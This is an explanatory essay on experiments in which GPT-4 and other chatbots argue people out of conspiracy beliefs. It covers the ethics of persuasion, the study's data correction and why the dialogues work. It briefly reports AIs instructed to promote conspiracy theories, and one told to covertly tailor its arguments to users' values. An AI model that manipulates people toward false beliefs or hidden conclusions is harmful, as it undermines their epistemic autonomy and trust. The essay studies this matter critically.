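# AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs: beneficial influence, autonomy and manipulation

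## What is being tested, and what do autonomy and manipulation mean?

A debunking dialogue is a conversation in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, instructed by researchers, argues against a conspiracy theory that a person believes. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested such conversations on 2,190 Americans. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and stayed down for at least two months. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory could raise belief about as much. The experiments bear on the psychological question of whether people who believe conspiracy theories respond to evidence, and on the ethical question of how one may change another person's mind for the better.

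Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) includes a conversation between an AI and a participant who believed that aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall. The participant said that every police officer in the city seemed to have come, that a video appeared to show an alien, and that the official story, a fight among juveniles, did not explain such a large response. The participant rated the claim 78 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI replied that police often send many officers to crowded places as a precaution, that a strange figure on a video can be a shadow or someone in a costume, and that a real alien visit would have drawn attention around the world. The participant then asked why the police had arrested no one and why the place was so brightly lit. After the AI gave ordinary explanations for these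 as well, the participant agreed that perhaps it was "truly just an overblown altercation" and lowered the rating to 12.

The other debunking dialogues in the 2024 study followed the same steps. A participant wrote down a theory and the evidence for it, and the AI condensed the theory into one sentence. The participant rated that sentence, talked with the AI for three rounds (about eight minutes), and rated the sentence again. The focal belief is the theory a participant names and discusses. A point is one unit on the rating scale, so the person in the Miami conversation moved 66 points.

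### The model and its instructions

The AI in these conversations is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes its replies by making these predictions repeatedly. Its developers also train it further to make its replies useful in conversation. The 2024 study used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI.

Which side a model argues depends heavily on its system instruction, a text that whoever runs the model places before the conversation and that the person chatting does not normally see. A shop might use one to keep its chatbot to questions about deliveries and returns. Costello and colleagues used theirs to instruct the model to "very effectively persuade" people to stop believing the theory they had named. They also included that theory and the person's rating of it, and asked the model to use simple language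 and hold a conversation in which people could reflect on their beliefs. The person's own reasons served as the opening message. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI but did not see the instruction.

The same program will often argue for a conspiracy theory if researchers change its goal. In 2026 Costello and colleagues also ran such conversations, which they called "bunking"; a plainer name is promoting dialogues. This could happen outside laboratories too. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, Rand warned people who ask commercial chatbots about conspiracy theories that someone may have instructed the model not to be entirely accurate or neutral.

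### The terms

In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" usually means a false or foolish theory. Philosophers mostly prefer a definition that leaves this open, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. The barest neutral definition requires only that a theory involve a conspiracy, which oddly makes the correct explanation of a surprise party a conspiracy theory. A loaded definition also requires that some other explanation be more probable, which excludes Watergate, the break-in and cover-up that ended Richard Nixon's presidency, because that conspiracy really happened.

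The 2024 study switches between the two usages. Its questionnaire included three true conspiracy theories, one of them about the tobacco industry. But one prompt the researchers tried out for sorting participants' answers gives the tobacco industry's concealment of the harms of smoking as an example of something that is *not* a conspiracy theory.

For judging persuasion, it works better to define a conspiracy theory neutrally, as a claim that powerful people secretly coordinated to bring something about. Someone who thinks that energy companies have suppressed a cheap, clean technology holds a conspiracy theory whether or not she is right. Most of the theories in these experiments are false, but some conspiracy theories are true, so an AI whose only task is to argue against whatever theory a person names will sometimes argue against the truth.

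Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving them reasons and evidence to assess. A mechanic does this by showing a customer her worn brake pad next to a new one. The customer can compare them herself, ask questions and still say no.

Now suppose that the mechanic leaves the wheel on and manipulates the customer by talking gravely about her children until she is too anxious to ask what is wrong with the old pads. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, cites a definition common in AI research, on which manipulation is intentional, covert influence that exploits people's weak spots as decision-makers. This fits the mechanic well enough, but it excludes some tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes nagging among these tactics, and people nag openly. Philosophers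 have not settled on a definition, so we can start with a broad one, that manipulation is influence that works by subverting, bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes it from both rational persuasion and coercion. Coercion works by force or threat, and the debunking dialogues use neither.

Epistemic autonomy ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief) is governing one's beliefs by one's own assessment of reasons. This can include relying on other people. A patient who cannot read an X-ray is still autonomous when she believes the radiologist, provided she has some grounds for that trust, such as knowing roughly what training radiologists have and hearing a second doctor agree. She would be less autonomous if she believed whoever spoke last and most confidently. Trust matters for chatbots too, because few people can check a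 string of claims about police procedure in the middle of a conversation, so they are partly assessing whether to trust the chatbot.

Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. A daughter practises it if she quietly blocks miracle-cure websites on her father's tablet. She may be right about the websites and may have told him nothing untrue, but she has taken over a decision he thought was his. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which includes a set of principles for how an AI should behave, counts epistemic paternalism as a violation of people's epistemic autonomy, along with propaganda and undisclosed nudging toward conclusions. The definition leaves open whether such paternalism is ever justified.

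### Where influence leads and how it works

The father with the tablet may well end up with truer beliefs about medicine. Whether his daughter respected his judgment is a separate matter, and people easily run the two together. When a conversation changes someone's mind, one can ask whether the person ended up nearer the truth, and one can ask whether the conversation moved them in a way that respects their judgment. Neither answer settles the other. All four combinations occur:

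| | By reasons the person can assess | Around the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Toward the truth** | A man thinks the 9/11 attacks were an inside job because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel. A friend explains that steel does not have to melt for a building to fall: at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit it has lost about half its strength. | A woman gets her brother to stop denying the moon landing by telling him that the whole family laughs at him. |
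| **Away from the truth** | Days after the Watergate break-in, a careful newspaper reader argues in good faith, from the official denials and the little that is known, that the White House had nothing to do with it. | In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago works on Othello's jealousy until Othello believes that his faithful wife has betrayed him. |

The point about steel is Rand's example of a good debunking argument, from his interview with The Wall Street Journal. The man who hears it learns something he can look up that bears directly on the reason he gave. The brother's new belief is true, but he has learned nothing about the moon. His belief rests on his family's opinion of him, and if he moved in with moon-landing deniers, the same pressure would change his mind back.

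The newspaper reader misled his listener without wronging her, because he gave her the available evidence, which happened to point the wrong way. Since she holds the belief for reasons, she can also drop it when better evidence comes out.

So a true belief doesn't prove that the persuader used fair means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation sometimes leaves its target better off, yet most people still think something can be wrong with it. The law does not always separate the means from the outcome. The European Union's AI Act, in the passage that Kong quotes, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under that wording, an AI that manipulated people into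 true and harmless beliefs would probably not be banned.

The table's two columns are less sharply separated than its rows. For example, some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more often when told that 90 percent survive than when told that 10 percent die. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, but a surgeon who chooses the first to win agreement is relying on something other than the patient's assessment of the risk. A persuader can also steer people by choosing which accurate facts to mention.

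The Miami conversation shows that a real case can be mixed, since the AI's conclusion was correct but some of its reasons were weaker. According to the fact-checkers at VERA Files, the police had come because roughly 50 teenagers were shooting fireworks at people and there was some looting. The fact-check from Central Florida Public Media (2024) includes the explanation that the supposed alien was a person walking with a shadow. The participant had said that there were no arrests. The AI accepted this and suggested that the police might have held the figure for a while and then let them go. The police had actually arrested four juveniles, which would have been a much better answer to the participant's doubt. The model had no internet access to look the event up, so it reasoned from what police generally do. Most of that reasoning was sensible, and the participant was free to question it and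 did, but it was partly guesswork, given in the same assured tone as the rest.

### Why debunking dialogues are a hard case

The debunking dialogues fall between two easier cases. If the AI had invented evidence or played on people's fears, few would hesitate to call the conversations manipulative, even if people ended up with accurate beliefs. Hardly anyone would object if it had only answered questions for people who wanted to look into a theory. The result of the actual dialogues looks good, because people become less sure of claims that are mostly false. The method looks like argument, and Costello and colleagues use the phrase "rational persuasion" when they discuss what such an AI does, but the AI was also instructed to be very effective at persuading people.

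That instruction fixed the conclusion before the conversation began. It included nothing about accuracy, finding out whether the theory was true, or giving way if the participant had the better argument. A critic could say that an AI with this goal treats people's reasoning as an obstacle and uses evidence only because it happens to work.

Persuasion isn't necessarily manipulative just because the persuader has already decided where the conversation should end. A doctor may be set on getting a smoker to quit, but most people wouldn't say she manipulates him by showing him the mortality figures. It plausibly matters more what she would be willing to do if the figures didn't move him, and whether he knows her aim. The smoker does know, because he can see she is a doctor and guess what she wants. People in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI, but that told them much less about what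 it was trying to achieve.

The principles in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* treat open argument and counterevidence as the opposite of manipulation, and the Miami conversation does well by that standard. But they also treat undisclosed nudging toward a conclusion as a violation of epistemic autonomy. An AI seems uncomfortably close to this if it steers someone toward a conclusion set by an instruction they cannot see, even if it uses only arguments.

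Does influence that moves people toward the truth respect their autonomy? And how does that influence differ from a capacity for manipulation, when a changed instruction can make the same program promote falsehoods? Philosophy alone will not settle these questions, because the answers depend largely on facts about the conversations: what in them changed people's minds, whether it works equally well for false claims, whether it still works once people know the AI's goal, and whether people become better at judging the next claim on their own.

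## What did the 2024 experiments find, and do the findings hold up?

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet. A belief may give someone a feeling of control in a frightening world, or of being among the few who see through the official story. If people believe mainly for these reasons, evidence should have little effect. Costello and colleagues thought that the evidence believers had been shown might instead have been too generic. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal misses much of what either finds convincing. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives, and the researchers ran the 2024 experiments to test whether this would reduce their belief.

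### How the experiments worked

For Study 1, in January 2024, the researchers recruited Americans from an online pool of people who take surveys for money, using quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, then named their own, which did not have to come from the list. They also explained how their evidence fitted with the accepted account of the same events. The AI then wrote its one-sentence summary, and participants gave the first rating. The researchers planned to analyse only people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory, rated it at 50 or more, and agreed that the AI had summarised it accurately.

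They then randomly assigned about 60 percent of people to a debunking dialogue. The rest talked with the same AI for three rounds about an unrelated topic, either the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats make better pets than dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the sentence again.

The unrelated conversations matter because ratings can drift without any persuasion. A person who answers 95 in a confident moment will often answer a little lower the next time, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Because participants were assigned to conversations at random, ratings in both groups should drift about equally. If belief falls further in the debunking group, the debunking is the likely reason.

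The conversations had only three rounds, but the AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, so participants got something closer to a short personal briefing than a chat.

The researchers ran Study 2 in February and March 2024, partly because they worried that rating 15 famous theories first might have suggested beliefs to people in Study 1. About 72 percent of those people had counted as believers, more than earlier surveys suggested. In Study 2 the researchers dropped the list. They also blocked pasting, to make it harder for people to have a chatbot write their answers, and asked people how they would behave toward others who believed the theory.

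### How far belief fell

In Study 1, confidence in the focal belief fell 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after an unrelated conversation, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 13.8 to 19.7. In Study 2 the difference was 12.3 points, with an interval of 10.1 to 14.7. Relative to its starting level, belief fell 21 percent in Study 1 and 19 percent in Study 2, compared with 1 and 3 percent in the control groups. Costello and colleagues originally reported these figures in 2024, before they corrected their data.

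An average fall of a fifth is large for a conversation of about eight minutes, but most participants still believed their theory afterward. In Study 1, 27.4 percent of people dropped below the midpoint of the scale after a debunking dialogue, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group. Nearly three quarters of those who had the debunking dialogue therefore still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. The published percentages imply that the average participant went from a little over 80 to about 65, roughly from "I'm fairly sure" to "probably", which is a much smaller change than the 66-point drop of the person who believed the Miami aliens theory.

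The effect also doesn't depend on the AI's phrasing of the belief. The AI wrote the summary that people rated, and an overstated summary would be easy to back away from. But 303 participants in Study 1 had named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15 on the list, which the AI didn't write. On the list's version, belief fell 12.0 points more in the debunking group, somewhat less than the 16.8 points for the AI's summaries.

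The researchers surveyed the people from Study 1 again after ten days and after two months. Both times, average belief was not significantly different from what it had been at the end of the conversation. This is the most surprising result in the study, because persuasion often fades within days. Its weakness is that people dropped out. Of more than 700 participants, 631 answered after ten days and 529 after two months. Those who stayed had started with about the same level of belief as those who left. The researchers also tried assuming that the 14 percent of participants they counted as missing had gone all the way back to their starting belief, and still found a difference of 12.7 points. But 14 percent is close to the ten-day dropout rate, and about twice as many people missed the two-month survey. The researchers did no follow-up for Study 2, so the two-month result comes from Study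 1 alone.

### Which beliefs moved

The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common kinds, and belief fell significantly in all but one. It fell even for theories clearly tied to political loyalties, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic.

How much a theory mattered to a person made more difference. Among participants who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their understanding of the world, the effect was 5.8 points, well under half the overall average. The interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect for this group might be substantial or close to nothing. This partly supports the psychologists whom the researchers set out to challenge. Someone who has built a view of the world around a theory has more to lose by giving it up, and evidence seems to move such a person less,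 though probably still to some extent. Belief also fell further among people with more trust in AI and in institutions.

The dialogues also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. In Study 1, average belief in the well-known theories, excluding the focal one, fell 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose 1.6 points in the control group. That average includes many theories that participants had never believed, so those ratings had little room to fall. Among theories that participants had believed at the start, ratings fell 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The fall in the control group is probably regression to the mean. Two months later, the groups still differed by about 5 points.

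This has at least two possible explanations. Someone who learns that the "melting steel" argument about 9/11 is weak may become warier of similar arguments about the moon landing, which would be a gain in judgment. Or the conversation may just have made the person more doubtful about anything that looks like a conspiracy theory, including true ones. A drop in belief in false theories is consistent with both explanations.

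All of these results are self-reported. To get closer to behaviour, the researchers asked people in Study 2 what they intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, people said they would be more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with those who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of the theory, but few had wanted to before the dialogue.

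The researchers also tried to measure action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each person's theory, which that person could sign. Many of the petitions did not oppose the theory at all. A participant who thought that the government was hiding aliens received a petition for more government transparency about aliens, which a believer would happily sign. Paid raters later checked 404 of the petitions, and most raters agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases. The researchers discarded the measure, so the 2024 study contains evidence about beliefs and intentions but none about what people went on to do.

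### Were the AI's claims true?

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to review all 128 claims the AI made in a set of example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true and one misleading, and found no political slant in any of them.

That score is impressive for a 2024 model that could not look anything up, but it comes from one person's ratings of a small sample from well over a thousand debunking dialogues. Checking only the AI's own claims might also miss mistakes it accepts from participants. In the Miami conversation, for example, the AI went along with the participant's mistaken belief that the police had arrested no one. Such checks also don't show whether the AI left out facts that favoured the theory.

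It also helped that the AI was nearly always arguing for the truth. Someone who argues that the moon landings happened can persuade people with accurate facts, because there are so many of them. A true conspiracy theory is the real test of an AI that has to argue against whatever theory it is given. In 1.2 percent of cases, participants named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as MKUltra, a programme in which the CIA secretly experimented on people in search of methods of mind control. The AI was still instructed to argue against these theories.

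Among people who named a true conspiracy theory, belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. About two dozen people at most named such a theory, and only some of them had a debunking dialogue, so we can learn almost nothing from this estimate alone. The researchers also compared these cases directly with all the others and found a significant gap of about 21 points, which is some evidence that the AI had a harder time talking people out of true theories. It's odd that they could measure this gap so much more precisely than the effect on true theories. The most likely reason is that the comparison estimated how much answers vary using the large majority who had named false theories.

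Even if the gap is real, we don't know what produced it. The model may have ignored its instruction and conceded that MKUltra happened. It may have argued badly because it had little evidence to use, or people may have known enough to resist its arguments. These explanations would give quite different grounds for trusting such an AI, and a sample of a couple of dozen people is too small to distinguish between them. In a separate test, Costello and colleagues later had an AI argue for false theories, and those dialogues did raise belief.

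### What went wrong with the data

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Journals use these notices to warn readers about a possible problem while they investigate. It is not a retraction. The researchers had reported the problem themselves, after learning that others would struggle to reproduce some of the published numbers from the public data. Phelan, the journal's communications director, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the rules for including participants differed between the article and the researchers' published code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

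Readers could have found some of this in 2024 by checking the published figures. For Study 2, Costello and colleagues wrote that they had excluded people who found the AI's summary inaccurate, about 9 percent. But they also reported how many people they had removed for naming no genuine theory or for rating it below 50, and those removals account for the whole drop from 2,277 participants to the final 1,553, so the exclusion for inaccurate summaries cannot have removed anyone else. In Study 1, the dropout rate they gave for the ten-day follow-up fits a starting group of 748 people, while the rate for the two-month follow-up fits one of 774. They seem to have used two versions of the sample in the same article.

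In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in the study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which they had first released in 2024. The corrected samples contain 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, a total of 2,094 rather than the 2,190 given in the original article. The main analyses now use the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

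Belief still fell by about 20 percent. The corrected summary of the study also repeats the original conclusions about the two-month follow-up, the spread of the effect to other conspiracy theories and the effect on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. It gives no new figures in points, so the detailed results here, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points and the 27.4 percent, are those originally reported. The researchers put their code, corrected figures and a record of the changes in a companion archive.

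The correction also resolves a smaller discrepancy. In 2024 the researchers reported calculating the uncertainty around the Study 1 result with a method that allows some people's answers to vary more than others', but their code used a simpler method that assumes equal variation. The corrected analysis follows the code. The choice of method can change the width of the intervals but not the size of the effect.

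The result does not seem to depend on a favourable choice of participants. Study 2 lost about 13 percent of its sample, and the main estimate barely changed. But re-analysing the same people can only show that the researchers calculated correctly, not that other researchers would get the same result with other people.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reproduced the results with students in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The article gives no numbers for these experiments, so we can't tell whether the effects were as large. Their independence is still valuable, because Costello, Pennycook and Rand also took part in the two follow-up studies with detailed figures, on antisemitic conspiracy theories and on election denial.

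### Did people just say what the researchers wanted to hear?

Participants in these experiments can easily guess what the researchers hope for, because an AI argues against their theory for several minutes and then a survey asks how sure they are of it. Some might report less confidence without believing the theory any less, either to be polite or to be invited to the next paid survey. Comparing the debunking group with people who talked about cats and dogs doesn't rule this out, because only the debunking group can guess the purpose.

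Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group had a debunking dialogue with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second group talked with it about working from home. A third group also talked with it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had evaluated their belief and concluded that it was a conspiracy theory, and that such theories are dangerous. The message made the researchers' view clear but gave no arguments.

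Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated conversation, and 9.3 points more than after the warning alone. The warning therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points relative to the unrelated conversation. If participants had just been trying to please the researchers, the warning should have lowered it much more.

Rabb and colleagues conclude that one cannot dismiss their results as an attempt to please the researchers. Their argument is strong, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that some people give ground out of politeness to the AI. A courteous partner who has just taken your reasons seriously and replied at length exerts more social pressure than a notice on a screen. People who were only being polite would have less reason to keep it up weeks later, in a survey with no conversation, so the follow-ups are useful evidence here too.

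About a month later, 896 of the participants returned. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so four fifths of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also declined over the month, probably through regression to the mean, so the gap between the groups had narrowed. The researchers preferred to measure how well the immediate change in people's ratings predicted the change a month later, where 1 would mean that all of it lasted and 0 that none did. The result was 0.49. This shows a lasting effect, but a less durable one than in the 2024 study, which found almost no fading in two months.

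The researchers also asked how favourably people viewed Jews. The debunking dialogue made no significant difference overall, but among the 266 people who started with an unfavourable view, ratings rose 7.3 points relative to the control group. A month later, in a simple comparison, the groups no longer differed significantly in this attitude, though they still did in their conspiracy beliefs. The dialogues had less effect on people who started with the strongest antisemitic beliefs, much as the 2024 dialogues had less effect on people for whom the theory was central to their worldview.

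The researchers in this study listed every claim that participants had made for the "Great Replacement", the theory that a hidden plan is replacing white populations. They found that 60 percent of the claims came from only one participant each. This helps explain why a standard rebuttal, such as a leaflet, tends to fail, since it would have to anticipate every claim.

### A smaller effect on election denial

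The effect is considerably smaller in a harder setting. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run before the 2024 presidential election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. In the second, some participants had an evidence-based debunking dialogue, some debated cats versus dogs, and some talked with an AI that insisted the fraud theory was false but was instructed not to use facts or reasoning.

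Hopkins and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* reports that, compared with the debate about pets, the debunking dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own specific claim about the election by 4.4 points. It lowered their belief that fraud had changed the outcome, which was the main question, by 3.6 points. On that question, the dialogue's 1.3-point advantage over the AI that simply insisted was not statistically significant. In the sample the researchers had specified in advance, the insisting AI did slightly better, lowering the belief by 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the dialogue.

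On people's own claims, by contrast, evidence clearly worked better than insistence, by 4.6 points. So a person might become less sure that a particular county had counted dead voters but still believe almost as firmly that someone had stolen the election, because that larger belief may rest on many other claims.

In their first experiment, the researchers also tried giving the AI a summary of the participant's values and telling it to fit its arguments to them without making it obvious that it knew them. This did no better than arguing from evidence alone. The researchers report in their summary that both approaches reduced people's confidence in their claims, but in the detailed comparison the values version did not do significantly better than bare insistence on either question.

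People were also more likely to quit when the AI argued from evidence. In the chat version of the first experiment, 15 percent of them left, compared with 7 percent of those whose AI merely insisted. If the most stubborn believers leave, the average among those who remain overstates the effect. The researchers checked for this by counting everyone who left as unchanged, and the effect on the main question stayed at 3.7 points.

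It isn't clear why the effect was so much smaller. The topic alone can't be the reason, because belief fell by 10.6 points among people who named election fraud in the 2024 experiments. Those people, however, had freely chosen it as a theory they found compelling, whereas Hopkins and colleagues recruited people for holding this belief, all from one party, as another election involving the same candidate approached. Hopkins and colleagues also used Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive. That probably explains only part of the difference, since Costello and colleagues found a fall of 11.0 points when they tried their original method on a Lucid sample. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also reports smaller effects, for theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when the event was only days old.

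### How the dialogues compare with other methods

Long before chatbots, researchers tried to reduce conspiracy beliefs with articles, videos, warnings and ridicule. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis by University of Salzburg psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz, pooled 273 measured effects from 56 samples and 27,996 people. The average effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and dividing effects by it allows comparison between studies that use different scales.

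| Experiment | Debunking dialogue compared with | Extra fall in belief (points) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Study 1 (as originally reported) | Unrelated conversation | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| 2024, Study 2 (as originally reported) | Unrelated conversation | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Antisemitic theories | Unrelated conversation | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Antisemitic theories | Warning without arguments | 9.3 | 0.46 |
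| Election denial, Study 2: own claim | Unrelated conversation | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Election denial, Study 2: fraud changed the outcome | Unrelated conversation | 3.6 | 0.11 |

The right-hand column exaggerates the advantage of the 2024 dialogues in Study 1, making them look about seven times as powerful as the average method. Everyone in that study had to start at 50 or above, and most started high, so their answers lay close together and one standard deviation was only about 15 points. On the main question in the election study, it was about 32 points. Using that figure, a fall of 16.8 points would be roughly half a standard deviation, which is still about three times the average for other methods. The election study's results are in the same range as earlier results from other methods.

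The better results fit what Stasielowicz found about the other methods. According to Dolan, people changed their minds more when an intervention checked the specific claims behind a theory (its dates, numbers and quotations), when it offered another explanation of the events, and when its arguments addressed the same belief that the researchers then measured. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism had less effect. A debunking dialogue does all three of the more effective things, and tailors them to one person's version of the theory. The experiment in *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways to find out which of these features matter most.

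Much of the older research has the same weaknesses as the dialogue studies, or worse ones. Stasielowicz judged that many of the older studies had a high risk of bias, largely because participants could guess the purpose, and most measured belief only right after the intervention. The 2024 study's two-month follow-up is rare in this field.

### People who don't take surveys for money

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans who had signed up to take surveys and were paid to talk to the AI. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the dialogues would work in other countries or on people who are active in conspiracy groups. Payment also keeps people in the conversation, while outside an experiment, someone annoyed by a chatbot can leave early.

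When the study came out, the researchers put a public version of their chatbot, DebunkBot, on a website, and tens of thousands of people visited it without being paid. Dollman's *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) found that 61 percent of those who finished were less certain of their theory afterwards, 23 percent were equally certain and 17 percent were more certain.

These numbers can't support strong conclusions. The site had no control group, so nobody can tell how many of the 17 percent became surer because of the AI, how many were joking, and how many just moved the slider a little. About 6 percent of visitors rated their belief at zero both before and after, so they had never believed their theory. Most visitors left without finishing, and about a third of those who finished kept their data private. Those who finished and shared their data were hardly typical believers, since 68 percent leaned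 Democratic and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Dollman particularly regrets losing the people too suspicious to share their data, because researchers would most want to study them.

Rabb and colleagues see a related difficulty with using such chatbots in public. A person who believes that a hidden group controls the media may well decide that a debunking chatbot is part of the plot, and come away more convinced. They suggest that being open about the AI's goal and instructions might help.

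## Why did people change their minds?

Suppose a woman thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag in the footage seems to wave. A chatbot tells her that a rod along the top held the flag out, and that the cloth kept swinging after the astronauts let go of the pole because there was no air to slow it. It adds a dozen other facts, on subjects such as rock samples and radio tracking, and is courteous throughout. By the end, she is much less sure that NASA faked the landing.

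The explanation that a rod held out the flag may have persuaded her because it addressed her own reason for doubting the landing. Or she may have skimmed the details and assumed that a case with so many facts behind it must be right. She may think an AI knows more than she does, or she may have found the chatbot so pleasant that it felt rude to keep disagreeing. Several of these could be true at once, but they have different implications for her autonomy. If the explanation changed her mind, she had a reason she could assess, whereas a pleasant manner would have worked just as well for a chatbot that told her the landing was a hoax.

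### Taking the evidence away

In 2024 Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo list the persuasive strategies it would use, then rate how much each was used in every conversation. By its ratings, the AI made extensive use of evidence for an alternative explanation in 83 percent of conversations, and relied less on finding common ground or expressing understanding. The researchers didn't systematically check these ratings against human ones. The strategies the AI used most also weren't necessarily the ones that changed people's minds.

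For *Just the facts*, the researchers changed the conversations themselves and looked at whether belief still fell. The experiment had 1,297 participants and eight versions of a debunking dialogue with GPT-4, including these:

| Change to the conversation | What it tests | Did belief still fall? |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds | Whether the effect needs a hidden aim | Yes |
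| They asked people to debate the AI | Whether a contest makes people dig in | Yes |
| The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Whether the effect needs rhetoric | Yes |
| The AI kept its explanations concise | Whether the effect needs long replies | Yes |
| The AI had to persuade without any counterevidence | Whether anything other than evidence is enough | No, or much less |

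Belief fell even when the AI obviously had a side, either because it announced its aim or because it argued back while a person tried to convert it. Costello told Nautilus that people had often suggested AI persuades because it seems neutral, but these results count against that explanation.

The last row of the table reads "no, or much less" because the researchers have described that result in two ways. Their 2025 summary reports no effect without counterevidence, while the November 2026 version of *Just the facts* says that removing the counterevidence "substantially reduced" the effect. The later wording is safer because each version of the dialogue had only about 160 people on average, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

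Even on the cautious reading, the result is strong evidence that neither friendliness nor authority is enough to explain why people changed their minds. The AI without counterevidence still argued fluently for the same conclusion, and nothing prevented it from using charm. Two of the later experiments mostly support this. In one, insistence without evidence barely changed people's belief in their own claims of election fraud, though it worked about as well as evidence on whether they thought fraud had changed the outcome. In the other, a warning alone reduced belief in antisemitic theories much less than a dialogue did.

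Methods other than presenting counterevidence may also work. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it with less conviction afterwards. This differs from arguing without facts, and it might work because people already know some of the weak points in what they believe.

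*Just the facts* also reports a mediation analysis, which tests whether a treatment works through some intermediate step, in this case the AI's tactics. Reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not account for the change. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions but not the tactics it used. An AI may well give more evidence to someone who asks good questions, and such a person may be more willing to change their mind anyway.

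Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. But people can misjudge what persuaded them, and "it had good evidence" is a more flattering explanation than "I liked it". A more telling result is that belief fell further among people high in actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for evidence against one's own views and take it seriously. If the dialogues worked by bypassing people's reasoning, these people would probably be harder to persuade, or at least no easier. Still, the same disposition might make someone quick to accept anything that resembles evidence.

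### Good evidence, or a lot of it?

Taking away the counterevidence removes both the answer to the person's own reason for believing and all the other facts, so the comparison can't show which of them changed people's minds.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for set positions on 707 British political issues in conversations with 76,977 participants. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the AI followed one of eight randomly chosen instructions. An instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Recasting the issue in terms of people's moral values was less persuasive than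 the basic instruction, as was deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience.

The researchers then measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations. When tested, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade people more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the models, instructions and training methods they tried, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

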